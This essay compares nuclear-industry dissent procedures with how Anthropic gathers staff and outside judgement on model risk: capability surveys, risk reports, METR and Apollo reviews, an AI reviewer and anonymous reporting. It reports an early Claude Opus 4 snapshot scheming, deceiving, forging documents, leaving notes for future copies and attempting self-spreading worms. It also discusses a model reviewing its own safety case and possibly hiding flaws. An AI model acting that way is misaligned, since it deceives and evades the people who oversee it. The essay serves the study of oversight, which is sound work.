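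An average can easily miss the few people who know about a specific problem. Suppose five engineers at a site with 800 staff understand the danger, and the survey is answered by 46 randomly chosen people, the average number per site in 2010. There is about a 74 per cent chance that none of the five is among them. If one of the five does answer, she can give management a low rating, but the results won't show that she is worried about the lid.

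An AI developer could run such a survey before a release and get a high score without anyone having judged the model. The result would still help the chair of a launch meeting interpret a lack of objections, which means little if a third of the evaluators say they would be afraid to object. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has asked staff at AI companies about reporting concerns, but someone would have to ask them about a particular model to learn whether they think it is ready.

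### A procedure for specific objections

The NRC wants plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which people can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. This is part of the safety culture policy it issued in 2011, after the damage at Davis-Besse and a large backlog of unresolved problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), managers at both plants created a climate in which workers who spoke up were ignored or punished, and this contributed to severe safety problems. The policy sets out what the agency expects but does not require plants to comply, as Lochbaum (2014) points out in *NRC and Safety Culture*, although retaliation itself is illegal.

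The NRC also has procedures for objections from its own staff. A differing professional opinion is a formal objection to a position that the agency has already adopted. An NRC history dates this procedure to about 1976 and says it was apparently a response to technical concerns that people had raised in public. Non-concurrence covers documents that managers have not yet approved, so it is the closer parallel to an objection before a model's release.

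Under the rules in NRC (2023), an employee who disagrees with the agency's position should talk to managers first. She then files a form that describes that position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects her view, and the alternatives. If she wants confidentiality, a manager can file for her, but the programme does not accept anonymous objections.

A panel, normally of three people, then reviews the case. The filer can suggest members, and one of the three should come from her list. Panel members should have no authority over her and, as far as possible, no part in the disputed position. They agree on a written summary of the issues with her, investigate, and send a non-binding report to the official who will decide. The design is otherwise careful, but it has a weak point because that official usually heads the office that produced the disputed document, and so has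 a stake in the answer.

An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's most senior executive or, in some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal, so someone in Roger Boisjoly's position at Thiokol would get only one hearing. Once the case is closed, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file, without her name if she prefers, and managers decide whether to publish it. She still has to carry out any work that follows from the decision.

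Under the 2023 rules, the NRC aimed to decide a case within 135 business days, or about six months, but sometimes took longer. An AI developer could release several models in six months. In March 2026 the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now set aside their other work, and a new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety so that serious ones get more attention. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said many objections had been "not all that safety significant". But the filer and the agency may disagree about how significant an objection is, and the screening decides this before the full review.

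### What happened to people who objected

Few people use these procedures. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions over about ten years. King (2026) put the total for both procedures at about ten a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions.

Reports conflict on how staff fared after dissenting. In 2014 the NRC described a survey of the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. Of the nine who replied, all thought management had heard their views, eight felt fairly treated and six had received an award. But Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an internal survey of people who had used non-concurrence. Three-quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities and 25 per cent reported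 verbal abuse. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

The difference may come partly from who answered. The favourable survey left out anyone who had quit, and people who had suffered for objecting were probably more likely to quit. The agency's Office of Enforcement later studied reprisal at the agency, and NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains a partly blacked-out copy of the study. Some people who had filed differing professional opinions before 2014 reported in it that managers had moved them to other jobs or excluded them from work. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published the full text of a page that had been blacked out and worked out from its percentages that nine people had answered. They were probably the same nine whose praise the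 agency had reported in 2014.

In the 2016 follow-up survey, every filer who answered reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum concedes that only one filer may have answered. These answers also don't prove that anyone retaliated. The NRC's inspector general confirmed in 2010 that several employees had received lower ratings in the period right after a non-concurrence, but could not show that the non-concurrence was the reason.

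NRC staff in general became less afraid to speak up over the years. In 1994 only 25 per cent of employees thought the climate for filing a differing opinion was favourable, and some called filing "suicidal to your career". The share who believed it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. In 2015, about 15 per cent of employees said they would not use either procedure, and 82 per cent of those said this was because they feared negative consequences. Fear would therefore keep about one employee in eight from using either procedure, far more than the handful who file each year.

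## Anthropic's staff surveys on what its models can do

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it asked 18 of its staff whether the model could do a junior researcher's whole job, and it used their answers as safety evidence. This differs from a nuclear safety culture survey, in which workers describe their workplace but don't have to judge the reactor.

Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4 (R&D stands for research and development), which a model would cross once it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic set this threshold partly because such a model might speed up AI research so much that the company's ways of assessing and controlling risk could no longer keep up. It also saw skill at AI research as an early sign that a model could do other kinds of research and act largely on its own.

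### Tests that became too easy

At first Anthropic used automated tests to check whether a model had reached the threshold. Most were small research tasks that would take an expert a few hours. A model that failed most of them could not do a researcher's job, so low scores showed that it was below the threshold. High scores were much weaker evidence that a model had reached it, because a researcher also has to keep projects going for weeks and work with colleagues.

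Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5's best attempt at one task made a piece of code run 252 times faster, and that its average was also above the threshold of 100. The model made the training of a small language model 16.5 times faster, compared with 4 times for an expert's solution. On a set of scaled-down research projects it scored 0.604, just over the threshold of 0.6. It did less well on a few tests, including one that required it to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 69 per cent of the complex checks and needed 90 per cent. But Anthropic decided that the group of tests that included the compiler task could no longer be used to rule anything out.

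The survey was a first attempt to measure how AI affected Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic could have written harder tests instead, but it thought a representative set might cost more and work less well.

### From 18 people to 16 and back

Anthropic recruited most of the 18 from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks and kept notes and transcripts. They then estimated how much more productive the model made them and answered the question about the junior researcher. All 18 said no, although two described the model as a near-complete replacement, with important caveats.

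Anthropic's rule was to count the survey towards ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Up to eight of the 18 participants could have said yes and still met the first condition. The median estimate was twofold, but the mean was 3.2 because a few people gave very high estimates. The median is a reasonable choice for a group this small, but it also means that those few people had no more effect on the outcome than if they had answered 3.5.

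The survey went from supporting evidence to a main source of evidence with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic said the model had roughly reached the limits of the automated tests, so the company relied primarily on staff impressions and a new survey of 16 people.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 | 18 |
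| What the company asked about | Completely automating a junior machine-learning researcher | Replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to tooling | Replacing an entry-level researcher |
| Number saying yes, as reported | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The question for Opus 4.6 covered the near future because a model's abilities depend partly on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could fully do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, but added in the same passage that some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Both statements can be true if "powerful" means more than three months of modest work could produce. That distinction is narrow, though, and an experimental scaffold had recently more than doubled the model's performance on one of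 the company's tests.

Outsiders were uneasy about relying on staff opinion from the start. In a November 2025 post that wunan copied to the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk thought the estimates for Opus 4.5 were inflated, but complained that Anthropic offered very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the decision to go forward based on a survey with "Yikes", but he also thought that releasing the model was right and that other developers' systems were worse.

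### What a "yes" would have changed

Participants were judging what the model could do, not voting on its release. The evaluator at the imaginary launch meeting could truthfully say that the model cannot replace a junior researcher and still believe that nobody has tested its biology skills properly. A colleague might think it can replace one and be happy to launch it with the right safeguards.

Even a majority of yes answers would probably not have stopped the release of Opus 4.6. For a model past the threshold, Anthropic's policy required a level of security that the company was already applying and a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every more capable frontier model, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective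 assessments of model capabilities". It published the Opus 4.6 report shortly after the launch.

The survey mattered more in the company's risk report that month. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. It wrote that if it became less sure of the first claim, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. Answering that the model could do this work therefore meant more work for colleagues and made the company's conclusion harder to defend in public.

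### Five people who got a message

The outside evaluator METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in May 2026. The review draws on the survey questions and on summaries of what happened afterwards, which Anthropic had shared privately. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

As the system card had disclosed, five of the 16 first chose something other than "unlikely" on the question about replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then messaged each of them directly to clarify what they meant. It reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. After these exchanges, the company wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

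One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised risk report and to restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements but the report had left out. It therefore wrote a second version of its review without those two complaints, but recommended that readers use the first, which covers Anthropic's original report. The corrections change the count by one person but don't address the first answers or how the company asked the question.

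The follow-ups were possible only because the survey was not anonymous. A short conversation is the easiest way to find out whether someone has misread a question about a technical threshold, and people's reasons may be more useful than their survey answers. But an employee may find it harder to insist on an awkward answer in a conversation than on a form, especially when she knows which answer prompted the message. At Thiokol in 1986, the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch also had to justify their position, while the people who favoured it did not.

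METR rated the follow-ups a minor problem. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although its only evidence was the company's summaries.

Asking only one side to reconsider distorts a count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 4 of 16 people think a model is likely to qualify and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The first count of "likely" answers is then six, made up of three people who think so and three who misread the question. If the company talks only to those six, the three who misread it will change their answers and the final count will be three, because nobody contacts the person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. Talking to all 16 would have produced the right count, four.

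### A question that leaned one way

The form also made a low-risk answer more likely. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's scale of required safeguards. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question had a heading about the abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it was fair to tell staff the survey's purpose, but that the heading could anchor them towards understating the model's abilities.

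A more serious flaw was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who saw a 40 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher by May had to tick the same box as somebody who saw no chance. If all 16 had believed 40 per cent, Anthropic could have reported the same zero. A risk report that calls a danger very low needs evidence that distinguishes those two situations, which this question could not provide.

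METR recommended an extra option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1 per cent, or a blank in which people could write any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more participants and a better account of how long each had used the model. (Other formats could help too, and they matter even more for a poll about release.)

### How far 16 answers can go

Suppose the 16 had been a random sample of a large technical staff. If a share *p* of that staff would say yes, the chance that all 16 say no is

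(1 − p)¹⁶

This probability falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 0.17. So even if none of the 16 said yes, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with about 17 per cent of the staff saying yes, or about 170 people in a staff of 1,000.

In the first answers, the figure was five out of 16, or 31 per cent, and with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 11 to 59 per cent. Some of those five probably misunderstood the threshold, so 31 per cent may well be too high. The true share probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the reported zero and 31 per cent, and most of the difference between those two figures comes from a handful of private messages.

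The samples are also too small to show whether opinion changed between surveys, even if the company had kept the wording the same. One yes among 18 for Mythos Preview would be compatible with up to about 24 per cent of a large staff saying yes, and zero among 18 for Opus 4.5 with up to about 15 per cent.

The company may not have wanted a random sample, however. For Opus 4.5 it chose people who used its tools heavily, and they were better placed to judge the model than an average employee because they had seen more of its successes and failures. But the result then describes a selected group of enthusiasts, so the 17 per cent calculation no longer applies in either direction. A larger sample would not fix that. It also would not turn the share of people who say yes into the probability that the model can do the job, since 16 colleagues who have tried the same tool on similar tasks can all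 make the same mistake.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models carried a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Examples of the model's mistakes that Anthropic had shared privately also helped. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. The outside evidence was good, but much of it came after the release and wasn't available in February.

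METR also raised an objection that a better survey could not resolve. A model might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only choose the direction of research. Every participant could then truthfully answer that the model can't fully replace a researcher, even if AI progress was speeding up enormously.

### Developers who felt faster

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because of a randomised trial it ran in 2025. The trial compared how long experienced open-source programmers took over their tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI but thought they were faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). METR (2026) puts the average error at 40 percentage points, so the typical participant must have thought AI made them roughly 20 per cent faster.

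The slowdown result is out of date. METR started a second trial and found by early 2026 that it could not trust the data. More and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI, and AI probably helped these people a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and its time measurements were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once. After talking to participants, METR (2026) thought it likely that AI now sped programmers up more than it had a year before. Bowley warns against treating the 18 per cent figure that some people took from this update as a measured result.

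The finding about self-knowledge may have held up better than the finding about speed. In METR's May 2026 survey on AI use, METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work than any other group it examined. METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, knowing about one experiment shifted their answers, which suggests that they had no firm measure of their own.

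The programmers' mistake makes Anthropic's result on replacing researchers more reassuring, because people who overrate AI should be too ready to say that it can do a colleague's job, and almost none of Anthropic's participants said so. But the programmers misjudged tasks they had just finished, while the 16 participants at Anthropic had to forecast what other people might get out of Opus 4.6 after three months of new tooling. METR was especially sceptical of such forecasts from people who had spent little time with the model.

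### Four times as productive

Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the typical answer was about four times. The programmers' overconfidence is a more direct problem for this figure. The company wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. Its system card for the next model, Opus 4.7, added details about the survey.

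A median near four would have exceeded the limit of three that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. The company had warned at the time that its limits would probably change. Even so, it had earlier treated this level of reported productivity as a reason to look more closely, and now treated it as compatible with its safety case.

People outside the company disagreed over what the figure meant and whether to believe it. If staff meant that they finished the same work four times as fast, AI must have cut their working hours by three-quarters, which is hard unless it helps with nearly everything. A tool that makes half of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged speeds up the whole only 1.8 times. Staff could also have meant that they produced four times as much, counting charts, prototypes and side experiments that nobody would have bothered to make by hand. Output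 can then quadruple while the value of the research rises much less.

Anthropic later published a measure that did not depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The calculation treats code from 2026 as no worse and no wordier than code from before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, eight times the code amounts to four times the programming, and programming is only part of research.

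There is some evidence for a large effect, but it supports only "more than two" and relies on a disputed assumption, while the fourfold figure comes from people estimating their own speed. Most plausibly, Mythos Preview helped a great deal, but the fourfold figure is uncertain. Even if staff are right about their own tasks, the company may not be advancing four times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computers and for colleagues to interpret the results.

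### From opinions to the pace of research

Anthropic gradually stopped relying on the question about replacing a researcher. It says its August 2026 risk report contains an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. By September the company was asking whether a model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from being able to substitute for those staff and that internal measures did not show such a doubling. Anthropic cited outside testing in support, and its summary of the decision does not mention a staff survey. It rated Opus 5.5 level with or slightly above Mythos 5.1 at AI research.

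Outside tests had limits too. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 chose poorly which information and measures of success to focus on. METR would have needed new, harder tasks to say more, as Anthropic had after Opus 4.5.

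Measuring the pace of research avoids some of the problems with polls, since nobody has to imagine what a model might do in three months. The first thorough outside attempt came in November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's team spent 11 weeks examining staffing, computing power, and performance data for released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

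METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for that share of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, a little under the company's threshold. The same calculation gives about 2.5 times at the top of METR's range and almost no effect at the bottom. Whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold can therefore depend on the method, much as it could on the choice of answer boxes in February.

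Anthropic's own figures were also close to the threshold. It said publicly in August that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

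Four days after METR published these findings, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's decisions on biology and misalignment but objected to this one, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR had judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. But a model can double the pace of research long before it can replace the researchers, so that judgement does not settle the dispute.

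Staff opinion was still part of the evidence, but an outside organization, METR, now collected some of it. METR's evidence on the pace of research included employee surveys and interviews with about 15 people, and its view of Mythos 5.2 rested partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Participants could explain their answers to someone who did not work for the company and was not preparing a launch.

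The public got less to check, however. METR could print the answer boxes and the table heading from the survey on Opus 4.6, so anyone could see what was wrong with them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for the study of the pace of research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

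## Anthropic: internal review, executive sign-off and anonymous reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's case for a model's safety is good enough. Other staff can help write that case, criticise it and report breaches of the policy, but they can't block the decision. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

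### From draft to approval

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff for feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and usually consults some trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models.

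Once they approve the report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with their decision and the staff feedback. Anthropic set up the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of the company's directors.

This procedure guards against one of the failures in the Challenger case, where engineers' objections never reached the officials in charge of the launch. At Anthropic, criticism of a draft has to reach the decision-makers and then the directors above them, even if the experts who wrote the draft think they have addressed it.

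The two executives can reject reviewers' criticisms, and the policy does not require them to respond or to record their reasons. NASA's formal dissent procedure gives an objector a hearing at the next level of management. An Anthropic employee whose criticism is rejected must rely on a director or trustee to notice it and ask about it after the executives have approved the report.

The board and the trust must both give explicit approval when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's own models add little danger because other developers' models already pose much the same risk. For example, the executives would need both approvals if the experts concluded that a model was very risky and the main reason to proceed was that a competitor already sold something equally dangerous. If the experts had rated the risk as low, the executives would not need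 this argument and could approve the report themselves. A dispute over the rating can therefore also affect who makes the decision.

### Before a model goes into internal use

Anthropic publishes risk reports on a regular schedule rather than with each model release, and the information in a report can be up to 30 days old when it is published. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Staff could therefore work with such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about those risks.

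Anthropic reviews a new model before opening it to internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes this review as much shorter than the one before a public release. It consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders and relies mostly on evidence from older snapshots of the model. For Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic began with limited use in places where it had better controls. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests.

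Mowshowitz was very happy that the review existed, but suggested that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, if the greatest danger lies there. The format also matters, because a short discussion among senior colleagues who want to start using a model is much like the imaginary launch meeting. Staff feedback on a risk report is at least in writing and goes to the board.

### What the February reviewers missed

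After approval, Anthropic shares the final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had promised to share the report with all staff who held regular clearance. It narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. The rest of the cleared staff still get a version with minimal redactions. Under the policy, Anthropic relies on these readers to complain if the public version leaves out too much. Because they receive the final report, the promise does not guarantee them a chance to comment before the decision.

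Even a large group of readers can miss something that nobody thought to include in the draft. The February 2026 report rated the risks from Anthropic's models as very low. METR (2026) found one section of it poorly supported, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a more basic omission that came to light later, in August.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the failure triggered no alerts. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised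 its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it now thought it more likely that other gaps of the same kind existed.

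It would be useful to know whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed the setting before April. If nobody had, a better way of collecting doubts would have found nothing. If an engineer had noticed it without realising that it mattered, a request for comments on the draft might not have helped either, because the draft did not mention the platforms. Asking the people who ran each system where the filters were off would have been more likely to uncover it.

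A tip from outside the company alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

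### The Stress-Testing Team's trial run

Anthropic had tried a more structured internal review in 2025, when it asked its Alignment Stress-Testing Team to review a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own against its developers or users. This internal red team looks for flaws in the company's methods for keeping models under control and in the evidence that those methods work. Anthropic explained on its Alignment Science blog that it wanted to find problems early and try out internal and external review before its policy made it depend on such a report.

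The writers finished their main draft on 20 August 2025 and sent it to the Stress-Testing Team and METR. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), both groups could read everything the company removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. The writers then revised the report, partly in response to the reviews.

The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Both groups of reviewers endorsed that conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence, and Anthropic published their reviews alongside the report. METR's agreement makes it less likely that the internal team agreed only out of politeness to its colleagues. But both groups worked from the same draft, so they could have missed the same problems in it, as the readers of the February report later did.

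The team also had an easier task than reviewers do just before a launch. Anthropic's policy did not yet require the report, and Claude Opus 4, the most important model it covered, had been on sale since May. A harsh review would have embarrassed the company without delaying a launch. Staff who are willing to criticise a safety argument three months after a release may find it harder in the last few days before one, when colleagues are waiting.

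Anthropic's 2026 policy does not include this arrangement. It calls for comprehensive internal feedback but does not assign the job to a particular team or require the company to publish its reviewers' comments. The policy is stricter about external review, which it requires when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it decides a model hasn't, it has no duty to commission an outside review. METR, which doubted the company's judgement on its July models, was given extensive access by agreement with Anthropic, although the policy didn't require it.

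The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap, because since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review whatever the executives conclude about the threshold. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one for the next. Under the policy, outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments will usually come after the executives have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

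### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic asks staff for feedback on a risk report, it asks whether the report is sound, so an employee could think the report is excellent and still consider the release a mistake. In 2025, an outside organisation did give a direct opinion on deployment.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. In its tests of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, it firmly told the model to pursue a given goal and put it in situations where deception would help. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, publicly or inside the company. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

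Anthropic's own testers had found similar behaviour and were already working on it. They linked much of it to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The company judged that, after further training, the final model deceived people about as often as earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the kinds of situations Apollo had studied. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and included Apollo's advice in the system card, the company's first to contain a detailed alignment assessment.

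Anthropic never released the version that Apollo had objected to, so it did not overrule Apollo. The advice was also easy to act on because it identified a specific snapshot and its problem, and covered internal use as well as public release. The next step was weaker, because the assurance that the problem was fixed came from Anthropic, which wanted to launch the model. The safest way to confirm a fix is to have the original objector test the model again.

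Apollo could be blunt because its staff did not work for Anthropic and their job was to find bad behaviour. The current policy is meant to preserve that freedom in formal external reviews. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on the company's goodwill. Reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Few employees could meet those conditions, although employees may know much more about the model than outside reviewers do.

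### A reviewer with access to staff messages

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic tried using an AI model, Mythos 5, as a reviewer with inside knowledge. It gave a copy of the model access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, then asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Anthropic included the review in the published report.

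The review began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section candid and largely faithful to the record, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. The leak weakens the evidence from those tests, because a model trained on a test may pass it without behaving as well elsewhere.

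The review also criticized Anthropic for redacting the whole account of an incident. It argued that the incident was among the most informative about how well aligned Anthropic's models were, and that the company could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail, but it published the report without doing so.

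Anthropic raised the risk rating from very low to low. The company said recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". According to the review, the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides.

The senior people had evidently shared their doubts with one another, but the public would not otherwise have known that the word "low" covered a real disagreement. The public still doesn't know how many people took each side or what evidence persuaded them. The dispute concerned only a move from very low to low, whereas Mowshowitz, who had just the published report, was inclined to call the risk medium.

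The praise in Mythos 5's review counts for little, because the model was one of the two main ones that the section assessed. If it had hidden aims of the kind the section tries to rule out, it would have had a reason to make the section look honest. The review's criticisms are more credible, because they make Claude models look less safe and staff can check them against the same messages.

A dishonest reviewer could pass that check by reporting two or three genuine flaws and leaving out a worse one, and staff who confirmed the genuine flaws would trust the reviewer more. Anthropic's policy addresses a similar risk by recommending very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate it.

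Anthropic also had a conflict of interest. It chose which channels the model could read, wrote the question and decided what to publish. It deserves some credit for publishing criticisms it had not yet addressed, including one about its own redactions.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed the same section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither and asked only for small changes. The reviewers could judge whether the argument was coherent, but without the internal messages they couldn't judge whether it matched what staff had been saying. Mythos 5 had access to those messages but wasn't independent of Anthropic. A company could get both access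 and independence by letting outside reviewers direct a model's search and read the messages it finds.

METR's later study of automated research came closer to this. METR had much more non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it.

### What staff may do once they know

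Slack messages are good evidence of what staff think because staff write them to get work done, not to answer a leading question like the one put to the 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6. The messages may become less useful now that staff know a model can read and summarise them for the public. In Kuran's terms, a larger audience makes people care more about their reputation. An engineer with a half-formed worry might phone a colleague instead of posting it, and a manager might post something reassuring with the next review in mind.

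Even without names, most of the senior people who argued over the August rating, and their assistants, could probably tell who "senior people" referred to. A junior employee who was the only one to question a particular test would be even easier to recognise.

The effect could also go the other way. An employee whose manager has dismissed a warning might post it in a busy channel so that the next review picks it up. This would get the warning to senior executives without a formal complaint. It would also tempt people to exaggerate their doubts or their confidence for the reviewer.

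Staff have other reasons to think that someone may be reading what they write. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. It also checks a large share of its staff's exchanges with Claude for signs that the model is misbehaving, and people review about 50 flagged cases a week. A company with dangerous models has good reason to do both, but an employee collecting documents to support a complaint may look, in a log, much like one preparing to leak them. This may deter staff from raising concerns even if Anthropic never uses the logs against anyone who does.

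### Reporting a breach anonymously

Anthropic also has a channel through which staff can anonymously report potential noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

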